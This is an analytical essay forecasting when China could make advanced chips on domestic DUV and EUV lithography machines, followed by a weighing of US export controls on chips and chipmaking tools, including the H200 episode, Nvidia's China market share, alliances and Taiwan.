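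TSMC began 7 nm production in 2018, 14 years after 2004. At the same pace from 2026, China would begin 7 nm production without foreign help in 2040, long after UBS's range of 2028 to 2031. Both dates could be right if UBS means immersion machines of any kind. ASML took five years to go from its first immersion machine to the NXT:1950i, which could print 22 nm chips but was far from making 7 nm chips in volume. The patents also concern lasers and light sources, while the Shenzhen project's main weakness, according to Reuters, is its optics.

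ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in 2024 that because of the EUV ban "China will lag 10 to 15 years behind the West", according to *ASML CEO says China is 10 to 15 years behind in chipmaking* (Tom's Hardware). If the lag is counted from TSMC's first 5 nm production, China would reach that milestone between 2030 and 2035. Tom's Hardware instead expects China to need at least 10 to 15 years to build its own EUV machines, which means 2034 to 2039 at the earliest. In September 2026, a senior manager at Zeiss put the gap at about 15 years, according to *EUV-Lithografie-Technologie* (2026). ASML and Zeiss would lose sales under wider controls, so they benefit if governments believe the EUV ban is enough.

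Patel is more optimistic about China. He answered "for sure" when asked whether it would have fully domestic DUV machines by 2030. He would not count machines with Japanese lenses or stages as fully domestic, but he did not specify immersion machines or a process node. He also expects China to have working EUV machines by 2030, though not many. Adding the five to seven years he allows for production problems gives 2035 to 2037, close to the AI Futures Project's earliest dates.

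News reports differ on the Shenzhen project's goal for 2028. The Star's *China's EUV goals not likely this decade* (2026) describes it as the start of mass production, while Reuters describes it as working chips from a prototype. At ASML, those two events were 11 years apart. The Star also quotes Ahn Jin-ho, the Korean EUV specialist, who thinks China could demonstrate a single EUV system but is unlikely to have one for high-volume manufacturing within a decade.

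| Date made | Forecaster | Milestone as worded | Date given or implied |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Fouquet, ASML | China "10 to 15 years behind the West" | 2030–35 or 2034–39 |
| December 2025 | Government goal, via Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2028 |
| December 2025 | People close to the project, via Reuters | Working chips from the EUV prototype | 2030 |
| Early 2026 | Wang Yangyuan and co-authors | Trial 7 nm line with only Chinese equipment | 2030 |
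| March 2026 | Patel | Fully domestic DUV | By 2030 |
| March 2026 | Patel | Working EUV machines, but few of them | By 2030 |
| April 2026 | Ahn, via The Star | EUV for high-volume manufacturing | Unlikely before 2036 |
| June 2026 | AI Futures Project | Immersion machines in large-scale commercial 7 nm production | 2032–38 |
| June 2026 | AI Futures Project | EUV machines in large-scale commercial 5 nm production | 2037–44 |
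| September 2026 | UBS, via TrendForce | High-volume production of immersion machines | 2028–31 |
| September 2026 | UBS, via TrendForce | EUV machines | Unlikely before 2036 |
| October 2026 | Langdao Silex, via Jo | Commercial EUV light source | 2029–31 |

Most of the dates before 2032 refer to prototypes, trial lines, single components or machines with no stated node. No forecaster in the table clearly predicts commercial 7 nm production on Chinese scanners before 2032, or commercial EUV production before the mid-2030s, unless one reads Fouquet's remark in the way most favourable to China.

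Public forecasting questions have similar problems. Metaculus, a forecasting website, asks when China will make a "fully functional EUV lithography machine", and the AI Futures Project points out that a single prototype might qualify. In 2024, the RAND Forecasting Initiative asked about Chinese immersion DUV, but the deadline was only about 16 months away, so the question gives little guidance about 2032. One participant also wondered why it covered only that technique, since China might try to skip straight to copying ASML's newest EUV machine. In 2021, CSET asked seven experts when China would have an internationally competitive lithography industry, a milestone that depends on foreign rivals as well as on China.

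### What could shorten the path

The base rates assume that China moves at ASML's pace. If it moves *s* times as fast, the formula becomes:

date = 2025 + (T − M) / s

Based on the product method's matches, China would have to move about 1.6 times as fast as ASML to start commercial 7 nm production by 2032, and 1.7 to 2 times as fast to reach EUV by then. With a 2036 deadline, China would only have to match ASML's pace for 7 nm and move 1.1 to 1.3 times as fast for EUV.

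China may have already moved that fast. If its serious EUV effort began in 2021, it took four years to reach a stage that took the world nine to 11 years after 1997. If the effort began in 2015, China was no faster. China also relied on salvaged ASML parts, which it will have to replace before it can build machines in quantity.

Some of China's advantages will last. It can skip dead ends such as xenon, which ASML tried in its light source before settling on tin. Alternative light sources might offer another route. One Chinese approach makes EUV light with an electrical discharge and uses a laser for some of the initial heating, which reduces wear on the electrodes. But according to a Chinese commentary cited by TrendForce, this approach still falls short of ASML's method in performance and reliability.

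China has also recruited people who know how ASML solved its problems. Reuters found that since 2019 China had offered chip specialists working abroad signing bonuses starting at three to five million yuan ($420,000 to $700,000). One recruit to the Shenzhen project received an identity card in a false name, then recognised former ASML colleagues who were also using aliases. Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology, now leads a team in Shanghai that filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months. In CSET's 2021 survey, experts rated skilled people as China's most important bottleneck, about as important as the combination of investment, blueprints and machines to inspect.

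Chinese state support removes a risk that slowed ASML's suppliers, which needed a business case before investing in parts for a machine that might never sell. The AI Futures Project expects Chinese demand to exceed 100 machines a year, compared with tens a year in the early years of EUV sales. A larger workforce would also help, but probably less than proportionally. One reader of the project's post suggested that progress might rise with the square root of the number of engineers, in which case doubling ASML's pace would take four times as many engineers.

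AI could shorten the work in ways that ASML's history does not reflect. An EUV machine runs on millions of lines of code, and coding agents can already help write and test them. AI can also improve the analysis of factory measurements and the software that corrects circuit patterns for printing distortions. Better simulations could replace some physical experiments, and automated laboratories could run the rest faster.

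How much time this saves depends on the share of the work that AI can speed up. If it makes a share *p* of the work *a* times as fast, then

new time = old time × (1 − p + p/a)

If AI made 40% of the work in a hypothetical 12-year project five times as fast, the project would take a little over eight years. If it did the same for 70% of the work, the project would take just over five. Mirrors would still take months to make and polish, and a thousand-hour reliability test would still have to run its full length, so a very large reduction would require AI to change the physical work as well.

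Chinese developers' models are only months behind American ones, so lack of access to good AI is unlikely to be the main obstacle. The AI Futures Project treats how much AI would speed up China's chip development as a major uncertainty. This possible speedup is also the best reason to take seriously the prospect of Chinese EUV before 2035. ASML can use AI too, but that would affect how soon China reaches parity more than how soon it reaches independence.

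### What could lengthen it

When ASML started developing EUV machines, Zeiss already led the world in optics and Trumpf in lasers. Many of China's suppliers, by contrast, grew out of university laboratories and have little experience of commercial production. The Changchun Institute of Optics got EUV light through the Shenzhen prototype's optical system in early 2025, but people familiar with the project told Reuters that the optics still needed a lot of work.

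Materials could delay an otherwise successful programme. Chinese companies have barely begun research on EUV photoresists, according to the AI Futures Project, and China still imports nearly all its KrF and ArF resists.

China must close every such gap to make advanced chips without foreign help. Suppose it needs domestic scanners, photoresist, inspection machines, atomic layer deposition tools and design software, and each has an 80% chance of being ready by 2036. If those chances were independent, the chance of all five being ready would be about one in three. The real chance should be somewhat higher, since the same government priorities and money support all five.

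Toolmakers also need wafers from a capable factory to find faults in their machines. ASML worked so closely with TSMC that a TSMC director described them as "one team". SMIC's engineers have less experience making the most advanced chips and may find it harder to tell whether a defect comes from the scanner or from another step. Low yields on SMIC's most advanced process leave fewer good wafers for testing, and because its factories are nearly full, each trial takes capacity from paying customers. Export controls on advanced etching, deposition and inspection machines could make testing at 5 nm even harder.

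Tighter limits on servicing, like those the MATCH Act's sponsors want, could slow or speed up China's progress toward making advanced chips without foreign help. If ASML's engineers stopped maintaining machines in China, SMIC would lose output and have fewer wafers to spare for tests. But Chinese engineers would then have to repair the machines themselves and might learn how they work. Tom's Hardware reported that ASML wants to keep control of maintenance partly to stop such knowledge from leaking. Chinese chipmakers would also have a stronger reason to accept domestic scanners. In July, Liu (2026) reported in *China's DUV progress not the biggest threat to ASML, analysts say* that analysts saw little risk to ASML's dominance unless Washington stepped in.

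### The deliveries since July 2026

The AI Futures Project published its base rates a few weeks before the news about Aishengna's machines. DIGITIMES's *China's 28nm DUV lithography enters fab validation* (2026) reported on 30 July that Aishengna had delivered its first five. A day earlier, The Straits Times had said deliveries were still to come that year. Five was also the planned output for all of 2026, so it is uncertain how many machines had been delivered by July.

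The effect on the forecast depends on how good the machines are. The AI Futures Project had expected Yuliangsheng to offer something like ASML's NXT:1950i in 2027. If Aishengna's machines are already that good, China is a year early, and the forecast for 7 nm production shifts to 2032 to 2035. If they only match ASML's machines from 2007, China has spent a year without getting closer, and the forecast shifts to 2034 to 2037.

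Korean experts cited in ANI's *China's DUV Tool Jolts Chip Industry, Yield Test Looms* (2026) expect the first factory tests of the tool's yield and speed to last two or three years. They estimate initial yields of 10% to 20%, while profitable mass production needs roughly 90%. Even if those tests produced a reliable 28 nm machine in 2028 or 2029, China would still need to develop one that could make 7 nm chips. ASML took six years to get from its NXT:1950i to a machine that could make them, and TSMC started production three years after that.

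The deliveries therefore justify moving the central estimate earlier by at most a year. They do more to reduce the chance of a very long delay. If chipmakers use the machines on wafers they intend to sell, Chinese engineers will get the production data that SMEE lacked for its 90 nm machine. Repeat orders in 2027, or use of the machines at 14 nm, would justify a larger change.

### By 2032

In 2032, ten years after the first broad chip controls, Chinese chipmakers will probably be using domestic immersion scanners to make 28 nm chips, and perhaps 14 nm ones. There is about a 30% chance that they will also be using them for large-scale commercial production at 7 nm. This judgement starts from the base rates and allows for the new deliveries, state pressure on chipmakers and faster research with AI.

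The Shenzhen project could well have produced working chips by then, but the chance of commercial 5 nm production with Chinese EUV is only about 5%. The chance of an all-domestic 7 nm supply chain in commercial use is perhaps 10%. Patel says only that it is "possible" for China to have a fully domestic chip supply chain by 2030. China's industry leaders want a trial line by 2030, but such a line could run at a heavy loss and make very few chips.

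China's output is very unlikely to come near the world leader's by 2032. Patel guesses that China might make around 100 DUV machines a year by 2030, though he calls this "a shot in the dark". Output would have to grow by about 70% a year from the 20 machines planned for 2027. Even then, machines delivered in 2030 would need time before they could be used in production, and they would not be EUV machines.

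### By 2036

Chinese immersion machines have about a 70% chance of being used in commercial 7 nm production by 2036. Most of the base-rate range falls by then, and China would need only to match ASML's pace. Chinese EUV machines have about a 25% chance of being used in commercial 5 nm production by the same year, because China would have to move somewhat faster than ASML did and avoid long delays in optics, resists and reliability.

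The chance that China builds an all-domestic 7 nm supply chain is about one in three. It could do so before it has commercial EUV lithography, since 7 nm production does not need EUV. China would then be independent at a node TSMC introduced 18 years earlier.

China has about a 5% chance of coming close to the leader's output in both quality and quantity by 2036. TechInsights' *The Chip Insider®– UV's Geopolitical Horizons* reports that Intel already uses ASML's next generation of EUV machines, which can print finer patterns, in volume manufacturing. ASML has shipped hundreds of EUV machines. If China started making them in 2036 at 50 a year, it would need six years to build 300.

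Patel warns that estimates for 2035 are extremely uncertain, and he can imagine China overtaking the United States in scale. He thinks this is more likely if AI takes longer than expected to pay off, because American companies might then earn poor returns on their data centres while China keeps building factories. If AI pays off quickly, he expects the revenue to fund a growing American lead.

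## Is the delay worth its cost?

China will probably depend on foreign machines to make its best chips until the mid-2030s, so American and allied decisions about what to sell will matter for several more years. Even Americans who agree that China is a dangerous rival disagree over whether to withhold finished chips, the machines that make them, or both.

### Who wants what

Jake Sullivan, the former national security adviser, wants tighter controls. In January 2026 he and Tal Feldman called for restricting every layer of the chip supply chain "to the limits of enforceability", according to Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026). In The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), Sullivan said the controls "should not be up for negotiation".

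The main reply from supporters of the export controls to those who favor selling chips is that Beijing will pursue self-sufficiency whatever Washington does. *U.S. Semiconductors and China's AI Military Ambitions*, from Perry World House at the University of Pennsylvania, argues that Chinese leaders know Washington could cut off chips at any time, and that a pause in the controls does not change this. If so, selling chips gives Chinese AI companies more computing power without making China more dependent on American chips.

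Many supporters of export controls care most about machines, because a lithography machine can work for 20 years while an AI chip is outdated within a few. Tom's Hardware reported that the MATCH Act, as introduced, would have ended sales and servicing of immersion machines for SMIC, Huawei, Hua Hong, CXMT and YMTC. Tighter chip controls also have support in both parties. At a Senate hearing on 3 December, the Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said that if advanced chips were reaching China, "that door must be slammed shut". The committee's senior Democrat, Elizabeth Warren, accused Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of boosting profits at the expense of national security, according to *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026).

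The opposing case is that America should sell China good chips to keep it dependent. *Trump Administration Gets H200 Chip Sales to China Right and Wrong* (2025), from the Washington technology think tank ITIF, argues that every sale Nvidia loses gives a Chinese competitor an opening. Sales also fund American research and keep Chinese programmers on Nvidia's CUDA software, which is hard to leave. Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, also favours exporting American technology widely.

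Huang said in spring 2026 that American policy had "already largely backfired", according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei braces for $12 billion in AI chip revenue*. He was more careful in his written testimony in December, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), where he said the world's AI systems should be built on American technology, but that America should get the best chips first and have more of them than any other country.

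Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, would restrict sales of chipmaking machines to China but allow sales of chips, according to *US Export Controls on AI and Semiconductors*, a brief from the law and economics research centre ICLE. Chinese companies that could buy the best chips would have less reason to pay for domestic ones, and Chinese foundries would still lack the machines they need to catch up. *The Right Way to Sell Chips to China* (Phillips-Robins and Tan, 2026) suggests capping the total computing power of any such sales, because limiting sales to chips a generation behind would not stop China from buying a great many of them.

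Beijing considers the controls coercive. Tao reported that on 17 November its Commerce Ministry said the new rule on remote access interfered with normal trade between Chinese and foreign companies. Washington's reversals give China a good reason to want its own chips even when foreign ones are available. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that China "cannot depend on the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". But China sought self-sufficiency years before the controls, and it has used its own export controls on rare earths in much the same way.

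Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading more than 2,000 companies towards 70% self-sufficiency across the chip supply chain by 2028. An analyst named Rasser, quoted in The Cipher Brief's *Export Controls Backfire*, called that date "not credible for leading-edge semiconductors".

### The H20 and H200, in order

If the dependence argument is right, Chinese companies should return to Nvidia when Washington lets it sell. Events since April 2025 provide a test.

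Washington halted sales of the H20 that month and agreed in July to resume them. In August President Trump defended the decision by calling the H20 "obsolete" and saying that China already had equivalents, according to ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY POD*. In September Beijing banned Chinese companies from buying Nvidia products, ITIF reports.

In December 2025 Trump announced that Nvidia could sell the H200, a much better chip, to approved Chinese buyers, a decision Sullivan called "nuts". A speaker at a Council on Foreign Relations briefing said the H200 was six times better than the best chip then available to China. That ratio fits a comparison with the H20, but Huawei's Ascend 910C has about three-quarters of the H200's rated speed and slower memory.

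The January 2026 rule capped exports to China at half of Nvidia's American sales and required exporters to check that buyers would not pass the chips to the military. Washington also collected a 25% tariff on the Taiwanese-made chips when they passed through the United States on their way to China.

By May, Washington had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, but Nvidia had not delivered any H200s. Tom's Hardware attributes this to incompatible demands from the two governments. Washington required buyers to use the chips inside China, while Beijing told them to keep Nvidia hardware for their operations abroad. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, who runs BIS, told Congress that shipments so far were "trivial" (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

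Beijing then let in some Nvidia H200 chips. Officials reportedly told companies they could buy limited numbers for training models but should prioritise Chinese chips for running them. By August, ByteDance and Tencent had each received about 10,000 H200s, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia H200 Chips Reach China in Small Shipments* (2026). James (2026) reports in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that each company's American licence is thought to have allowed up to 100,000, but that most had to stay outside the mainland.

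In early November, two people told Reuters that about 600,000 H200s were sitting in Hong Kong because Beijing would not approve large imports. On paper, those chips have about two-thirds of the computing power that Epoch AI expects from all the AI chips Huawei makes in 2026. Beijing withheld approval despite demand for the chips. A server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan (about $900,000) on the mainland, three times as much as a year earlier, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

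On 17 November Colette Kress, then Nvidia's interim chief executive, said the company had stopped shipping US-approved AI chips to China and had no plans to resume. AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) notes that she gave no reason. Nvidia had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October.

That revenue seems too low for 600,000 chips in storage. At an assumed $30,000 each, $2.4 billion buys 80,000 chips, while 600,000 would cost $18 billion. Nvidia may not yet have recorded the stored chips as sold, or other companies may have brought some of them to Hong Kong. The estimate from Reuters' sources could also be too high.

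### How much of the market does Nvidia still have?

Published figures for Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market range from 66% to zero.

| Share | Period | Source and measure |
|---|---|---|
| 66% | 2024 | Bernstein, AI processors |
| 55% | 2025 | Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, AI chips |
| 34% | First half of 2026 | IDC, number of AI chips shipped |
| 0% | Spring 2026 | Huang, apparently new data-centre sales |
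| 8% | "Coming years" | Bernstein, a forecast |

The figures for 2024, 2025 and early 2026 fit a steady decline. By zero, Huang probably meant what Nvidia's annual report said, that the company was "effectively foreclosed" from China's market for data-centre computing. IDC's 34% implies almost 700,000 Nvidia chips in six months, so IDC must have counted something else, perhaps chips that distributors already held or cheaper cards that need no licence. Demand for such cards is large. In October Reuters reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered more than 3 million of Nvidia's RTX Pro 5500 graphics cards, with a total list price of over $35 billion.

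Huang's figure of zero was also soon out of date. Huawei expects about $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, an average of $3 billion a quarter, so Nvidia's $2.4 billion in one quarter was not far behind. These figures cover only new purchases. Nvidia's share of the chips already running in China is probably higher, because companies keep using the ones they bought earlier.

### What the test can tell

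The episode weakens the dependence argument as a guide to current policy. Chinese companies wanted the chips, but their government decided how many could enter. ITIF cites Beijing's September 2025 ban as proof that the American ban had served China's purposes. Yet if Beijing can keep Nvidia out on its own, allowing American sales does not take customers away from Huawei. ITIF responds that Washington should drop its 25% charge and use trade talks to demand access to the Chinese market. Nobody has tried that, but Beijing would have to give up its goal of self-sufficiency in chips, on which it has spent more than a decade and well over $100 billion.

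Software is also a weaker tie than ITIF suggests. AI Frontiers' *Exporting Advanced Chips Is Good for Nvidia, Not the US* (2025) argues that people who expect hardware sales to secure software loyalty misunderstand how AI works. DeepSeek gave Huawei, but not Nvidia, early access to its V4 model so that engineers could tune it for Huawei's Ascend chips. The published model still runs on Nvidia's chips, so users can switch between the two companies' hardware.

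Huawei can already sell every AI chip it makes, and the price of its Ascend 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20%. More H200s would have lowered Huawei's prices before they reduced its output. Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argues in ChinaTalk's *AI Hardware Net Assessment* that Huawei cannot catch Nvidia. His argument weakens the claim that banning finished chips quickly creates a strong competitor, though it applies less to the 2030s.

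The episode cannot show what China would have done if Washington had never restricted sales. The dependence argument may have been right about the years before 2018, when Chinese companies still preferred foreign chips. By 2025, Beijing had watched Washington cut off ZTE, Huawei and then the whole country, and a new offer could not undo that experience.

Chinese companies also had other sources of computing power while Beijing was holding back the H200s, such as Nvidia chips they could rent in Malaysia. The American rule against large rentals took effect two days after Kress announced the halt, so no one knows whether Beijing would have let more H200s in once rented computing became scarce.

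### When will AI matter most?

The value of a delay depends on how soon AI gives the leading country a lasting military or economic advantage. If that happens by 2030, a three-year delay from export controls could cover most of the competition. If the advantage builds slowly until 2050, the same delay matters less, and China would have decades to recoup its investment in a stronger chip industry.

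Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, supports strict controls because he expected extremely capable AI as early as 2026 or 2027. Thompson thinks that if the big advances in AI take a decade or more, the controls will mostly have created competitors to American companies. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis has said that China will win in the long term because of the restrictions, "unless AI does something in the short-term". ICLE's brief presents these views without arguing for any of them.

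A simple calculation shows how sure one needs to be. Let *p* be the chance that decisive advances come while the controls are still holding China back. Let *B* be what the controls are worth in that case and *C* what they cost on balance if the advances come later. The controls are worthwhile if

p > C / (B + C)

If *B* is four times *C*, a chance of early decisive advances above 20% is enough to justify controls. If *B* and *C* are equal, the chance must be above 50%. Someone who thinks that leading in AI could decide the balance of power will therefore support controls even if such advances seem unlikely.

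Brookings argued in February 2026 that the case for the toughest controls had weakened because AI progress had levelled off. GPT-5.5 has since far outperformed GPT-5 on CAISI's tests, so that premise no longer holds. Rapid progress raises *p*, but it does not prove that the leader can keep its advantage, because Chinese developers have stayed only months behind.

The controls may matter more for how much AI China can run than for how good its models are, a point Patel makes in ICLE's brief. A trained model does little for an economy or an army until it runs on a large scale, which takes many chips. But Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that smaller models, which do not need the most advanced chips, are becoming more valuable as more people use them. More than 700 million people in China had tried generative AI by June 2026. The chip shortage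 should therefore hurt most in work that needs the largest models or millions of copies running at once.

Timing also affects which controls are useful. A chip can be in use in a data centre within a year of its sale, but a lithography machine must be installed and tuned before it can make chips. JP Morgan estimates that SMIC then needs about eight months to turn a blank wafer into a finished Ascend processor, compared with about three months for similar chips at TSMC. Limits on chips and rented computing could therefore affect Chinese AI in 2027 or 2028. A new ban on machines would have little effect before about 2029, but it could then matter into the mid-2030s, until Chinese machines replaced those China could not import.

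The online essay *Chip production policy won't matter as much as you'd think* argued that such policy is too late if decisive AI is near and irrelevant if it is far off, because the winner will then be whoever uses AI best. After readers objected, its author added that export controls on chips probably would matter. The essay doesn't consider the period in between, from about 2028 to 2036, when controls on chipmaking machines should have their greatest effect.

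### Lost sales and strained alliances

American companies lose sales, and the research money those sales provide, when Washington restricts their customers. The losses have done less harm than the toolmakers predicted. ICLE cites SemiAnalysis's finding that customers outside China made up for the lost sales within a few quarters, and that the first two years under the controls were among the best in the American toolmakers' history. But those years fell during an AI boom, and the same losses would do more harm in a slump.

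The controls strain alliances, as the Dutch government's opposition to the MATCH Act shows. ASML now has less to lose, since TrendForce reports that China's share of its system sales fell from 19% in the first quarter of 2026 to 14% in the second. But Washington will need Dutch and Japanese cooperation for years, and forcing the two countries to comply could make that cooperation harder to get. Acting alone also has a drawback, because allied companies took over some of the business that American companies lost under earlier American controls. The November rule extends the strain to countries such as Malaysia and Brazil by requiring licences for chips sent there.

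### Older chips and other countries

Chinese companies now have roughly 30% of the world market for older chips, the ones used in cars, appliances and industrial machines, according to DW's *China's chip ambitions shake up global tech industry* (2026). John Lee, a Berlin-based consultant, told DW that Chinese expansion would push down prices and was already doing so for silicon carbide wafers, which go into high-power chips. The export controls contributed to this expansion by making it hard for Chinese companies to move to newer chips. But Beijing was subsidising chip factories long before 2022, and selling China more AI chips would not close those factories.

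In AI, the worry is that other countries will build their systems on Huawei's technology. Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* recommends selling China capable chips, though not the best, to weaken its incentive to improve its own. But for now, Huawei has too few chips for its Chinese customers and has shelved plans to sell them widely abroad. If Nvidia supplied more of those customers, Huawei could have more chips left to export. The danger will grow if Huawei expands production as planned.

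Chinese AI models are already spreading abroad. They had about 15% of the world market by late 2025, DW reports. Customers can run many of them on American chips, so their success does not depend on Huawei's.

### Giving up a threat

Washington has already lost some of the bargaining power it had from controlling AI chip exports. The H200 licences followed talks between Trump and Xi, but Beijing then kept most of the chips out, so it is unlikely to concede much in return for the next such offer.

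Sullivan would answer that the controls are meant to deny China the technology, so Washington loses nothing by giving up a bargaining tool it should never use. But a government that refuses to trade the controls away might still want to threaten a sudden cut-off in a crisis. China's requests in the 2025 trade talks suggest that it still badly needs foreign high-bandwidth memory. It also needs spare parts and service for its ASML machines. A servicing ban would cut China's output, but Washington and its allies would lose one of the strongest threats they have left.

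### Taiwan

TSMC makes Nvidia's chips in Taiwan, which China claims as its territory. Stratechery's *AI Promise and Chip Precariousness* argues that China has a powerful reason to leave Taiwan alone as long as it needs TSMC, because a war would probably destroy the factories. Export controls weaken that reason, because China has less to lose from a war if it cannot buy TSMC's best chips anyway. Once China can make its own, lifting the controls may not restore the old dependence. The American AI industry still relies on TSMC.

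Selling AI chips to China would not necessarily restore the dependence. Oxford Economics' *US chip exports unlikely to derail China’s local production push* (2026) estimated that full Chinese imports of the H200 could raise Taiwan's output of electronic components and boards by 5.6% that year, but Beijing rejected most of that trade. More computing power could also strengthen China's armed forces and make an attack more tempting.

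Nobody can tell how much these effects matter compared with China's political aims or the American military response it expects, so concern about Taiwan is a weak reason to either tighten or loosen the controls on AI chips. Thompson's argument is stronger for the many ordinary chips that Chinese companies still buy from Taiwan, because cutting off that trade would give China much less to lose in a war and do little to slow its AI development.
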